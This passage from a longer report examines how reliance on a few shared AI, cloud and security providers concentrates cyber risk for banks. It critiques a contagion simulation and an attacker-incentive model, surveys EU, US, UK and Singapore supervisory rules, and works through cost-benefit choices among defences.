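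According to the ESRB, the EU financial system depends on a limited number of providers of AI models, cloud services and cybersecurity, and many firms run the same or very similar technology. The ESRB gives no market shares. Adrian and colleagues report that supervisors have few standard measures of concentration and may not know where the most important dependencies are. The evidence therefore clearly points to concentration, but nobody seems to have good figures for its extent.

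Suppliers that look independent may depend on the same model or cloud, so counting contracts would not be enough to show how many firms one provider's failure could hit. EU rules require many financial firms, but not all, to keep a register of their technology suppliers. The ESRB warns that these registers may miss suppliers further down the chain and open-source components.

The number of banks that use a provider can also be misleading, because a few banks matter far more than the rest. Nagaraj and Lee, economists at the US Federal Reserve, cite a study of the US system for large payments, which found that an attack on the five most active banks would affect about a third of the network by value. A provider that serves only those five could therefore pose a greater risk than one that serves a hundred smaller banks.

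In Computer Weekly's *US breach reinforces need to plug third-party security weaknesses* (2025), the risk-management company SecurityScorecard says that breaches at suppliers affected 96% of Europe's largest financial firms within twelve months, up from 78% two years earlier. The 96% figure doesn't show how concentrated the risk is, because it could come from a few breaches at shared suppliers or from many unrelated ones. For example, a firm with 300 suppliers, each with an independent 1% chance of a breach, would have a 95% chance of being exposed to at least one.

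### Shared services that have failed

Failures of shared services have already disrupted finance, including CrowdStrike's faulty update in July 2024. Adrian and colleagues also point to the February 2025 outage of TARGET, the payment services run by the euro area's central banks, and to a 2023 technical fault in the Bank of England's high-value payment system. They say these episodes showed that an operational problem can spread to core financial markets.

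The breach of SitusAMC shows how a theft from one provider can affect many firms without interrupting their operations. SitusAMC handles loan and mortgage documents for US banks and other lenders. It learned of the intrusion on 12 November 2025 and announced ten days later that the stolen material included accounting records and legal agreements related to its clients. It said data about the clients' customers might also be affected. Computer Weekly names JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup as SitusAMC clients, but doesn't report that either confirmed a loss.

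On 25 November, thirteen days after the breach was discovered, SitusAMC was still searching the names of affected files and folders for its clients' names. Some banks may therefore not have known whether the intruder had their documents. They could do little to speed up the search because the evidence was on SitusAMC's systems.

None of these was an attack on an AI system. The closest AI cases, the Drift thefts and the Trivy and LiteLLM campaign, were thefts of data and credentials, and neither stopped a large group of banks from working.

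### A simulated attack on an AI vendor

*Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) simulates an attack on an invented system of 60 AI vendors and 220 banks, because there was no real case to study. The average bank uses about 11 of the vendors, and the largest vendor serves 194 banks. The banks also have 1,400 financial exposures to one another.

Each run begins with one compromised vendor and lasts about a month. Every day, a compromised vendor has a 10% chance of compromising each vendor that shares at least one bank with it. It also has an 18% chance of recovering, after which it is immune.

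In the model, a compromised vendor can also damage the banks it serves. Each bank has an impairment score from 0 to 1, which rises by between 0.10 and 0.35 each time a vendor damages it. This damage is more likely at banks that rely heavily on AI and on that vendor. Once a bank's score reaches 0.4, it starts passing losses to other banks. A bank with a $10 billion exposure to it then loses $2.2 billion (55% of the exposure, multiplied by 0.4). A bank defaults when the losses reaching it exceed 94% of its regulatory capital.

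| Vendor compromised first | Vendors compromised at peak | Banks impaired at peak | Banks that default | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top tier | 43 | 128 | 8.1 | $1,612 billion |
| Middle tier | 22 | 71 | 1.4 | $194 billion |
| Low tier | 6 | 12 | 0 | $0 |

The mean loss is about 8.3 times higher for top-tier vendors than for middle-tier vendors, although top-tier vendors score only 3.1 times higher on the model's measure of importance. According to Leytes, this is because top-tier vendors have more customers, including more of the largest banks, whose defaults spread further.

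All the data are synthetic, and Leytes warns against treating any of the figures as a forecast for a real institution. Leytes works for NICE Actimize, which sells banks software to fight fraud and financial crime and is therefore the kind of vendor the model describes. The paper also offers a tool for spotting the most dangerous vendors in advance. But the same simulator produced the data for training and testing the tool, so its good results are weak evidence of how well it would work on real vendors.

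Much of the modelled damage comes from the paper's assumption that vendors can infect each other merely by sharing a customer. The average vendor shares a bank with 41 others, so it infects about four of them on the first day. By the paper's formula, it would infect nearly 23 before recovering if it didn't run out of uninfected vendors to reach, compared with the usual estimate of 12 to 18 people for someone with measles.

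Real intruders need a path from one company to the next. LiteLLM's attackers probably got in through a scanner it had installed, and the Drift intruder used stored tokens. Leytes acknowledges that real spread depends on shared code and identity systems. If the daily chance of infection were below about 0.4% instead of 10%, outbreaks among the vendors would usually die out, and the paper has no data to favour either value.

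The same assumption makes the 8.3 hard to explain. A vendor with 41 neighbours has only about a 1% chance of infecting none of them on the first day. An attack that starts at a middle-tier vendor should therefore almost always spread to most of the sector, as one at a top-tier vendor does, unless middle-tier vendors have far fewer neighbours than average. Yet the table shows a peak of 22 compromised vendors when the attack starts at a middle-tier vendor and 43 when it starts at a top-tier one. The explanation about large banks doesn't account for this gap, because it concerns only what happens after vendors are compromised.

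The model also treats a software failure as a default, although a bank whose fraud model is down can normally still repay what it owes. In the earlier example, a bank that stopped screening payments lost an extra $140,000 a day. If all 220 banks lost that much each day for 30 days, the total would be about $0.9 billion, or about $13 billion if fraudsters sent ten times as many payments throughout the 30 days.

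The simulated loss is more than a hundred times the larger figure. The example bank is only mid-sized, and besides the cost of fraud, it might also face withdrawals by frightened customers. But the main simulations leave out such withdrawals, so the trillion-dollar loss depends on the losses they assume banks pass to each other.

Banks in the model also never recover, because no step in its algorithm lowers a bank's impairment. Two average hits in the first week are enough to make a bank pass on losses for the rest of the month, even if its vendors have already fixed their systems. A real bank might switch to simpler rules within a day.

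The simulation is therefore better for comparing assumptions than for estimating losses. For example, doubling vendors' recovery time raises the mean loss from a top-tier attack by 45%, to $2,342 billion. The rise would probably be smaller if banks could recover on their own.

### Does a longer customer list attract attackers?

The simulation assumes that the first break-in has happened. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that how likely a break-in is depends on how many firms share the target. They work for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Federal Reserve Board, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views.

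They consider an attacker who can go after either one firm or a model that many firms share. The shared model is harder to attack, and the attacker runs a greater risk of punishment. But the harm grows with the number of firms that depend on the model, while the cost of the attack stays the same. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker prefers the shared model when

λMK − C > λv − c

Here K is the number of firms that share the model, M is the harm to each of them, and v is the harm from attacking one firm alone. C and c are the costs of the two attacks, including expected punishment. λ measures how much the attacker values harm, whether as a source of profit or for its own sake.

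Suppose attacking a provider costs a criminal $10 million and brings in $1 million for each bank the provider serves, while attacking a single bank costs $0.5 million and brings in $2 million. With λ set to 1, the provider becomes the better target once it serves 12 banks. If better security doubles the cost of attacking the provider to $20 million, the threshold rises to 22 banks, so a provider with 20 banks is no longer the better target.

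Security helps much less against a hostile state that wants to cause damage. If λ is 10, the state prefers to attack the provider once it serves at least 3 banks, and doubling the cost raises that minimum only to 4.

Nagaraj and Lee also let the attacker decide how much effort to put in. The yearly chance of a successful attack then rises in proportion to the number of firms, until it reaches 100%. The twenty-bank example assumed a fixed 1% chance. If each bank that uses the provider instead adds 0.05 percentage points, twenty banks face a 1% chance and forty face 2%. Doubling the number of banks therefore quadruples the expected number of failures, from 0.2 to 0.8 a year.

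Nagaraj and Lee conclude that a charge for relying on a shared model should rise with concentration, much as the largest banks have to hold extra capital. Suppose a twenty-first bank joins the provider and raises the yearly chance of failure from 1% to 1.05%. This adds 0.01 expected failures a year among the other twenty banks. If a failure costs a bank $100 million, the newcomer costs the others $1 million a year in total, and a charge of that size would make the newcomer take that cost into account. Nagaraj and Lee don't propose an amount, because they have no measurements of what attackers want or can do.

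### Testing the argument

The argument holds only if the attacker gains more with every additional firm. This is plausible for sabotage, since an outage at the provider reaches all its customers without further work. It is less certain for theft, because someone has to search the stolen data and find a way to profit from it, and a provider can't pay an unlimited ransom. The Trivy attackers obtained secrets from about 2,500 organisations, but far fewer have confirmed that an intruder used theirs. AI agents could reduce the work needed to exploit so many victims, which would strengthen the argument.

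The cost of the attack must also grow more slowly than the gain. A provider with more customers has more money for security. If every additional bank paid for protection that added $1 million to the cost of an attack, the provider in the example would never become the better target. Nagaraj and Lee state this condition, but their mathematics can't establish whether it holds for real providers.

Many attackers don't compare targets this carefully. The gang that took over Ray clusters searched the internet for any server that would run its commands. For such attackers, a provider's weaknesses probably matter more than how many customers it has.

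Most cyber incidents in finance have affected single institutions without harming the wider system, according to the ESRB. Nagaraj and Lee argue that this record is weak evidence about attacks by a state that wants disruption, because most of the incidents were the work of criminals who avoid well-defended targets. They also prove that the worst losses all come from attacks on the shared model.

However, the proof assumes that there is an attacker who wants to cause disruption, succeeds with a fixed probability, and does more harm than anyone else could, so the result is true almost by definition. The reply gives banks and supervisors a good reason to rehearse an attack that has never happened, but it is a poor basis for setting a charge because even a long period without such attacks could not be evidence against it.

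### Are large providers safer?

A charge on concentration could do harm if it drove banks to weaker systems. If it led the twenty banks to go back to running their own systems, the expected number of failures would double from 0.2 to 0.4 a year.

There are good reasons to think large providers are safer. Nagaraj and Lee describe the shared provider as the best-defended target. A large provider can employ specialists that a mid-sized bank can't afford, and it can fix a flaw for all its customers at once, whereas separate banks would install the fix at different speeds. Adrian and colleagues report that firms in emerging economies rely more on small vendors for custom-made financial software, which can mean slower patching.

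But large providers aren't necessarily secure. Researchers have broken the isolation between tenants on Microsoft's cloud several times, and Hugging Face used the same administrator credential on many of its clusters. Neither Adrian and colleagues nor Nagaraj and Lee compare how often attackers breach large providers and banks' own systems. The 1% and 2% in the example are guesses, so a bank probably can't prove that its provider is twice as safe as its own systems.

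How much safer the shared provider needs to be than a single bank depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. If each failure does the same harm, the provider is better as long as its yearly risk is below each bank's 2%. If harm grows with the square of the number of failures, the provider's yearly risk has to be below about 0.14%, less than a fourteenth of a single bank's.

A firm with unusual software may have some protection, because an attacker who breaks into it learns little that works elsewhere. Adrian and colleagues say that AI is so far less effective against custom-made systems, but that advanced models can find flaws in old and specialised code that few human attackers understand, so this protection may not last.

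### Would a second provider help?

The twenty banks could reduce the risk of all failing at once by splitting up between two providers. The table assumes that each provider has a 1% chance of failing each year. In the last row, both providers run on the same cloud, whose failure accounts for half of that 1%.

| Arrangement | Expected failures a year | Yearly chance that all twenty fail | Average harm, if it grows with the square |
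|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty separate systems | 0.4 | Practically zero | 0.55 |
| One provider | 0.2 | 1% | 4.0 |
| Two independent providers, ten banks each | 0.2 | 0.01% | 2.0 |
| Two providers on one cloud, ten banks each | 0.2 | 0.5% | 3.0 |

Independent providers make it a hundred times less likely that all twenty banks fail together. The shared cloud removes most of this benefit, and a bank may not know that the providers share one. A single bank also gains nothing by choosing the less popular provider, because its own risk is 1% either way. Banks therefore have little reason to spread across providers unless someone rewards them for it.

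A bank could also use both providers, keeping one as a backup. If the providers are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is 0.01%. If they share a cloud, it is 0.5%. The backup still halves the bank's risk of losing the service, but a bank that believed the providers were independent would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of fifty.

A second provider makes confidential data more likely to leak. If both providers hold the same loan files, a thief needs to break into only one of them, and the yearly chance of a leak rises from 1% to almost 2% if the providers are independent. The bank also has another set of keys, logs and connections to protect. A backup provider therefore suits the fraud model, which the bank needs every minute, better than the loan assistant.

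The two providers may have other points of failure in common besides a cloud. A bank that switches between them through its AI gateway can lose both if the gateway fails or an intruder takes it over. The providers may also use the same open-source inference server, so a single flaw in it could expose both on the same day.

Nagaraj and Lee point out that dividing a network into separate parts contains an attacker who can enter only one part, but does almost nothing to stop one who can enter them all with the same credentials. Likewise, a backup provider gives a bank little protection against an intruder if one administrator account controls the bank's access to both providers. Separate accounts and keys would cost the bank little. If both providers run on the same cloud, the bank can do little about it except choose a different backup.

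A government can also cut off several providers at once. The ESRB reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had suspended all customers' access to some of its most advanced models, citing US export controls. A European bank whose main and backup providers are both American could lose both through a single US export-control order, even if the two share no technology.

Even a fully independent backup may not have room for everyone. Suppose two providers each serve ten banks of similar size. If one provider fails and its banks all switch to the other, the second provider's load doubles. It can cope only if it normally leaves half its capacity unused, which is expensive with GPUs. A bank that tests its backup on an ordinary day wouldn't discover the shortage, because the other nine banks aren't switching at the same time.

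## What do financial supervisors require?

A supervisor could find that shortage by asking all ten banks which provider they would switch to. Whether it can require an answer, or ask the provider the same question, depends on the country and the legal force of its rules. Authorities can punish a firm for breaking a law. Supervisors also issue guidance on what they regard as good practice, and they may question a firm that ignores it but often do not penalize it. A proposal has no force until the authorities adopt it.

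| Document | Status | Whom it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Law, applied since January 2025 | Most financial firms, and technology providers that EU authorities designate as critical |
| European Central Bank letter, July 2026 | Supervisor's request, with an end-October deadline | Banks the ECB supervises |
| US rule on reporting computer incidents | Law | Banks and their service providers |
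| US model-risk guidance, April 2026 | Guidance that the agencies call unenforceable | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| US third-party guidance, 2023 | Guidance, in effect until a replacement is final | Banks |
| US third-party guidance, September 2026 | Proposal | Banks and credit unions |
| US framework for AI supervision, November 2026 | Aid for bank examiners | National banks and some others |
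| UK critical third parties regime | Law, but it binds a provider only after the Treasury designates it | Providers whose failure could threaten the financial system |
| Singapore's AI risk guidelines | Guidance, put out for comment in November 2025 | All financial institutions |

### The EU's resilience law

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has no separate rules for AI, but it covers digital services that a firm buys on a continuing basis. These would include the example bank's hosted model, document store and rented GPUs.

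Article 4 makes proportionality a legal principle. A firm must manage its technology risk in a way that fits its size, its overall risk profile, and the nature, scale and complexity of its business. Supervisors then judge whether the result is adequate. For incident reports, testing and supplier contracts, the principle applies only as far as the individual rules provide for it. The example bank could therefore defend a slower recovery plan for the loan assistant than for the fraud model, but it could not use its medium size to justify leaving a supplier out of its records.

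Every contract for a technology service must state where the provider will store and process data, and must require the provider to help when an incident affects the service. If the service supports a critical or important function, the Act also requires the bank to have the right to inspect and audit the provider, and a plan for leaving without interrupting its own business. The bank remains fully responsible for obeying the law whatever the contract says.

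Banks must test the systems behind critical or important functions at least once a year. Firms selected by authorities must also undergo a harder test at least every three years, with testers imitating real attackers against live systems. The yearly tests would probably cover the fraud model because the bank needs it to process payments safely.

The deadlines for reporting a major incident are short. Suppose the bank learns at 9 a.m. on Monday that someone has copied its loan files, and classifies the incident as major at 3 p.m. It must send a first notice within four hours of that decision, so by 7 p.m., and in any case within 24 hours of learning about the theft. A fuller report is due within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final report within a month of the fuller one. But the bank can't begin this process until it knows about the theft. A client of SitusAMC, for example, might have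 had nothing definite to classify while SitusAMC was still working out whose documents the intruder had taken.

DORA also lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities oversee some technology providers directly. They choose providers by how much harm a failure would do and how hard they would be to replace. Their first list, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as well as data-centre operators, telecoms companies, consultancies and suppliers of market data. It did not include OpenAI, Anthropic or any other company whose main business is developing AI models.

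The overseers can demand documents, inspect premises and make recommendations. A provider that withholds information or obstructs an inspection risks a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. But they can't force a provider to follow a recommendation. If it refuses, national supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks suspend or end their use of the service. If the provider is a large cloud company, this might hurt the banks more than the provider, so the threat may not be very credible.

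### The ECB's July letter

The ECB wants banks to move faster than the yearly and three-yearly tests the law requires. In a July 2026 letter, it gave lenders until the end of October to produce plans, including better backup and recovery, to counter AI-enabled cyber threats, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). The letter is not a law, but banks can't easily ignore it because the ECB can follow up with binding orders.

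The article, which relies on unnamed sources, also says euro-area banks must map how they and their suppliers use AI, and be able to switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. In mid-October, about two weeks before the deadline, one source said significant gaps remained at some firms. Some may have closed them in time.

### What the example bank would put in its register

A bank can't map its suppliers' use of AI without a reliable list of suppliers. DORA requires banks to keep one, called a register of information, which covers every contract for a technology service. Supervisors can ask for the whole register, and the EU authorities use the data to decide which providers are critical.

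Suppose the example bank is in the euro area and its loan assistant depends on three outside contracts. Simplified, the entries might look like this:

| What the register records | Hosted model | Document store | Log monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | A cloud company's Irish subsidiary | The same subsidiary, under another contract | A US monitoring company |
| Service | Answers from a generative model | Database and storage | Watching the gateway's logs for faults |
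| Function supported | Staff questions about loan documents | The same | The same, and the bank's other generative applications |
| Data location | Ireland | Ireland | United States |
| Data sensitivity | High | High | High |
| Critical or important function? | No, because staff can read the agreements themselves | No, unless other lending systems use it | No |
| Subcontractors | None known | None known | The same cloud company |

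The last row is the most useful because it shows that all three services depend on one cloud company. But the bank would have filled it in voluntarily, because the register requires details of subcontractors only where a service supports a critical or important function.

That test is mainly about interruption. A function is critical or important if disrupting it would seriously damage the bank's finances or the continuity of its services. A day without the loan assistant would do neither, so the bank answers "no", although a leak from any of the three services could expose every borrower's file. A supervisor might disagree, because a function also counts if its failure would seriously impair the bank's compliance with its legal duties. A cautious bank would record the subcontractors of any service that holds highly sensitive data, even if it answers "no".

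The register also has no entry for the AI gateway itself if the bank uses free open-source software without a service contract. In March 2026, a bank could have been running the LiteLLM malware even if a search of its register for LiteLLM found nothing. DORA's detailed rules require banks to track open-source libraries, but only those used by services that support critical or important functions. The example bank would need a separate software inventory for the rest.

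A register is also valuable to intruders, because it shows which supplier to attack to reach a particular bank. Supervisors who collect registers from many banks have to protect them, and public agencies can be breached too. FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* reports that the US Treasury's financial-crime unit took some systems offline after an unauthorised user got into part of them.

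### What binds a US bank

The Bank Service Company Act, which is much older than generative AI, lets US supervisors examine a service that an outside company performs for a bank as if the bank performed it itself. Another binding rule requires a bank to tell its supervisor about a serious computer incident within 36 hours of deciding that the incident qualifies. A service provider must alert its bank customers as soon as possible if an incident has disrupted, or will probably disrupt, its services for at least four hours.

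Both duties depend on disruption, so an intruder who quietly copied the example bank's loan files from a provider while everything kept working might trigger neither. Other federal standards and state laws deal with stolen customer data, but the 36-hour rule is less useful against theft than the EU's deadlines.

The documents that US agencies issued in 2026 have much less legal force. In April, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. Model risk is the danger that a bank relies on a wrong model or misuses a model. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The fraud model fits this definition. The guidance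 does not cover the loan assistant, because the agencies excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving".

The guidance says little about break-ins, but some of its advice would help with a tampered model. It recommends comparing a model's predictions with what later happened. A bank that did this every week would have a better chance of noticing if its fraud model went from stopping 70% of fraud to stopping 65%. The guidance also covers vendors' products. But the agencies say they won't criticise a bank for failing to comply with the guidance, and they expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

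Three weeks later, the OCC reported that AI was "significantly transforming" cyber threats to banks, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* (2026). The agencies had said in April that they would soon ask for information about how banks use AI, including the kinds of AI they had left out.

### A lighter rule for suppliers

In September 2026 the same three agencies, joined by the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), proposed new guidance on third-party providers. They later extended the comment deadline from 16 November to 16 December, as Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports.

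The banking agencies think banks and examiners have been using the 2023 guidance on third-party risk management as a checklist. Under the proposed replacement, a third-party relationship deserves closer oversight only if a failure or attack could cause a real violation of law, material financial harm, or significant disruption to operations or customers, according to National Law Review's *Banking Agencies Propose to Replace the 2023 Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*. There must also be a "material likelihood" of that outcome.

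The likelihood condition is hard to apply to a large AI provider. In the earlier example, any of the twenty banks that shared a provider could argue that a 1% yearly chance of failure isn't material. The proposal directs examiners to give weight to a bank's reasonable judgment, so all twenty might supervise the provider lightly. A bank could also argue that 1% is material when a failure would mean losing every borrower's file.

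The proposal would also narrow what counts as a third-party relationship. An arrangement with no written agreement or no clear payment would be unlikely to qualify, which probably excludes most open-source packages. A bank would not have to oversee subcontractors just because its provider uses them, and would rely on the provider to do so. This would save small banks much paperwork, but the Trivy attack reached LiteLLM's users through a scanner that most of them had no reason to know about.

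Under the banking agencies' proposed guidance, banks could accept some risks they cannot remove, for instance where they lack the bargaining power to change a contract. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) points out that banks would still be liable for what their providers do when performing regulated banking work. The agencies could still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

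Community banks have the least bargaining power. Most of them rent their core system, which keeps customers' accounts and processes transactions, from one of a few companies. The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC issued a separate statement in September about supervising these core providers. National Law Review's *Proposed Interagency Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* describes the two documents as a split strategy that loosens expectations for banks and puts more direct pressure on the dominant core providers. This makes sense where a bank can't realistically switch providers, because the supervisor can press the provider on behalf of all its customers. The statement covers only certain services of core providers, so it would not apply to a separate company that sells a community bank its AI model.

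### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (November 2026) addresses the systems that the April guidance left out. It introduces a framework to help examiners evaluate banks' use of AI in normal business. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for what US law calls artificial intelligence.

The OCC's supervisory framework has sixteen components under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Its cybersecurity component extends to the infrastructure around a model. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists access management, the integrity of data and models, secure development, monitoring, incident response and recovery. The framework also treats an agent's permissions and tools as part of the attack surface.

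The OCC thinks the usual service agreements with suppliers and security reviews of them may not be enough. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* says banks should consider whether they can see what a supplier's AI agents do inside their systems, whether the supplier must warn them before it changes a model, and whether they may test, restrict or stop the service. A supplier can add AI to a product the bank already uses, so a review from the year before may be out of date.

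Examiners can use four illustrative tiers to decide how strict a bank's controls should be. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) explains that Tier 4, the lowest risk, is for tools that people control and that expose no customer or financial data. Tier 1 is for systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or finances. The OCC reasons that a simple program allowed to start payments can be more dangerous than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal text.

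The loan assistant would fall between the two, because people control it but it handles confidential files. An examiner who looked mainly at autonomy might rate it too low, since the dishonest borrower's attack didn't depend on autonomy. But the framework also includes the sensitivity of the data and the scope of the system's permissions, and examining either should lead an examiner to the assistant's file tool.

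The framework creates no new requirements, and National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* notes that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Banks will probably do so anyway, because they can use it to anticipate what an examiner may ask.

Before it came out, examiners from the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC were already asking banks about the limits on their AI agents, how to shut the agents down, and whether the banks use Chinese-developed technology, according to Khaleej Times. The question about Chinese technology could be awkward for a bank that followed Hugging Face's advice to keep a model ready for investigating break-ins, because the model Hugging Face used was Chinese. Such a bank should be able to show that the model runs on its own machines and can't connect to anything outside.

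### The UK and Singapore

UK banks must identify their important business services and set a limit on the tolerable disruption to each. They must stay within that limit even when a supplier causes the disruption. For the example bank, card payments would be such a service, and the fraud model would matter because payments depend on it.

UK regulators can also supervise providers directly under the critical third parties regime, whose detailed rules took effect in January 2025. The Treasury first has to designate a provider whose failure could threaten financial stability or confidence in the system. The regulators can then demand information, investigate, and restrict the provider's business with financial firms. A year after the rules took effect, the Treasury had not designated any providers. Until it does, the regulators have to rely mainly on what banks can obtain through their contracts.

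UK authorities do not plan new AI requirements for banks and prefer to work with the industry, according to Khaleej Times. They are encouraging the largest banks to consider recovery systems that are independent of their main technology. They are also asking banks to use advanced AI to find and fix their own flaws.

Singapore has gone further towards guidance written for AI. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines that cover generative AI and agents as well as older models. A firm would keep an inventory of its AI systems, rate each by its possible impact, complexity and how much the firm relies on it, and apply stricter controls to those with higher ratings. An inventory organised by AI system would show at once that the loan assistant depends on a gateway, a model provider and a document store. The EU register lists these dependencies by contract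 and leaves out any that have no contract.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) addresses AI through guidelines, which are not binding, though it considers a firm's compliance with them when assessing the firm's risk. Its notices on technology in general are binding and require a bank to report a serious incident within one hour of discovering it.

### Providers that nobody can examine

A supervisor's power over an AI provider can depend on how the bank buys the model. Suppose two EU banks use the same OpenAI model, one through Microsoft's cloud and the other directly from OpenAI. Microsoft is on the EU's list of critical providers, so EU overseers can inspect the service behind the first bank's contract. They can't do the same with OpenAI unless it is also on the list. The second bank has to negotiate its own audit rights, and its supervisor sees only what the bank can obtain.

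The gap is wider for US credit unions, because the NCUA has had no general power to examine their technology suppliers since a temporary law expired at the end of 2001. This may be why it did not join the statement on core providers. If a company serves both a bank and a credit union, the OCC can examine its work for the bank, but the NCUA has to rely on the company's cooperation and what the credit union can find out.

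Supervisors have nobody to designate for many open-source packages, because volunteers maintain them, often without a contract or payment from the banks that use them. For these packages, supervisors can only require banks to know which ones they install and to check them.

### Why authorities extend the old rules

Few authorities have written cyber rules specifically for AI. Crisanto and colleagues find that authorities are strengthening their existing frameworks, because advanced AI requires firms to carry out established practices faster and more intensively but doesn't change the foundations of cyber resilience. The OCC says that the risk comes from what a bank uses a technology for, so a separate category for AI would overlap with the risk categories that banks already manage.

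The attacks of 2026 mostly support this view. LiteLLM's team failed to cancel an exposed key, and Hugging Face gave one service the same administrator credential on many clusters. Rules against both mistakes existed long before generative AI. Detailed rules about AI would also become outdated quickly, and firms might treat them as a checklist, as the US agencies say happened with their guidance on suppliers.

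The argument is weaker where an existing rule sets a timetable. DORA's detailed rules require automated scans for known flaws at least weekly on systems that support critical or important functions. If a bank scans its fraud model's server on Monday mornings and a flaw becomes public that afternoon, the bank could comply and still not find the flaw for almost a week. An attacker with a good AI model might need only hours to exploit it. Authorities could fix this without mentioning AI by making the deadline depend on how quickly attackers are using new flaws and whether they can reach the system.

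## Which defences are proportionate?

Even with deadlines for fixing flaws, a bank has to decide which defences to pay for, because it can't afford every one that would have stopped a past attack. A proportionate choice depends on what each AI system can access, how much harm an intruder could do with that access, and how much of that harm each defence would prevent for its price.

### Four steps

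The example bank can start by listing its AI systems and what each can access. It should base the list on each system's credentials, because a system's purpose is a poor guide to its access. The loan assistant only answers questions about loan documents, but its credential may open every loan file.

The bank then estimates the harm from disclosure, alteration and outage separately for each system. A thief who copied the loan files might cost the bank $20 million in lawsuits and lost clients, while a day without the assistant would cost a few thousand dollars in staff time. In the earlier example, a day without fraud screening cost $140,000, and a small unnoticed change to the fraud model cost $10,000 a day. A leaked fraud score, however, is worth almost nothing to anyone.

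Next the bank looks for the most likely route to each serious harm. For the loan files, that route is probably a stolen credential, an exposed server or a tampered package, since criminals have used all three against other organisations. An attack through a GPU's memory chips takes far more preparation and works only on certain hardware.

Finally, the bank buys the control that reduces expected loss the most per dollar, recalculates, and repeats until no remaining control would reduce expected loss by more than it costs. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the loan files are stolen in a given year. The expected loss is 5% of $20 million, or $1 million a year. The table compares four controls, with invented costs and effects.

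| Control | Yearly cost | Cut in the remaining risk | Yearly saving on its own | Yearly saving after the controls above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | $40,000 | 40% | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| A short list of permitted outbound addresses | $60,000 | 30% | $300,000 | $180,000 |
| Network segmentation | $120,000 | 25% | $250,000 | $105,000 |
| Confidential computing for the document store | $250,000 | 10% | $100,000 | $31,500 |

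The savings shrink down the list because each control can only save money on thefts that the others haven't already prevented. Segmentation would be well worth buying on its own, but after the first two purchases it saves less than it costs. However, it also protects the fraud model. If that saves another $50,000 a year, the total is $155,000 and the bank should buy it. Confidential computing costs more than it saves here, whatever order the bank buys the controls in.

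The 5% yearly chance is uncertain. If it were 1%, the credentials would still save $80,000 and cost $40,000, but the outbound list would save only $36,000 and cost $60,000. The ranking of the defences would stay the same, because changing the chance scales every saving by the same proportion. The bank can therefore be more confident about which defence to buy first than about how many to buy.

*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide, uses similar steps. Its example shows why the weakest system shouldn't always get the most money. A hypothetical manufacturer has two sets of data worth $100 million each, one with an 80% chance of a breach and the other with a 60% chance. By the guide's formulas, the company should spend $3 million on the weaker set and $4 million on the other, because after $3 million the weaker set is already the safer of the two. The guide assumes that spending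 reduces risk fastest where defences are weakest. This assumption fits a server without a password better than an old system that nobody can patch.

### How much is worth spending?

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, derived a limit on what a firm should spend to protect one set of information. They considered a firm that already has basic defences and is thinking of adding to them. The net benefit of spending another z dollars is

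[v − S(z, v)] L − z

L is the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that someone attacks. An attack succeeds with probability v without the extra spending z and S(z, v) with it, so the expected loss before that spending is vL. If a breach of the loan files would cause a $20 million loss, someone attacks them in half of all years, and one attack in ten succeeds, then L is $10 million, v is 0.1, and vL is $1 million.

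The firm should keep spending as long as another dollar removes more than a dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb assumed that each extra dollar achieves less than the last, and tried two families of formulas for how S falls as spending rises. In both, the best amount to spend never exceeds about 37% (1/e) of the expected loss. The example bank should therefore spend at most about $370,000 a year to protect the loan files. The credentials, outbound list and segmentation together cost $220,000.

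The best amount to spend is often well below the limit. Suppose spending z dollars cuts the chance of theft from v to S = v/(1 + z/250,000), the simplest of their formulas, so that the first $250,000 halves it. At $250,000, the remaining expected loss is $500,000, and spending plus expected loss comes to $750,000. At $370,000, the expected loss falls to about $403,000, but the total rises to $773,000. The bank's best amount is therefore $250,000, or 25% of the original expected loss, and under this formula the best amount is never a larger share.

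In the other family, protecting very vulnerable information costs so much that the firm should not spend more on it. With one set of values, extra spending is worthwhile only if an attack's chance of success is between about 10% and 70%. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a planned sale of a business unit that is almost public knowledge. A bank might reach the same conclusion about a deal document that a dozen outside advisers already hold.

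### Where the limit fails

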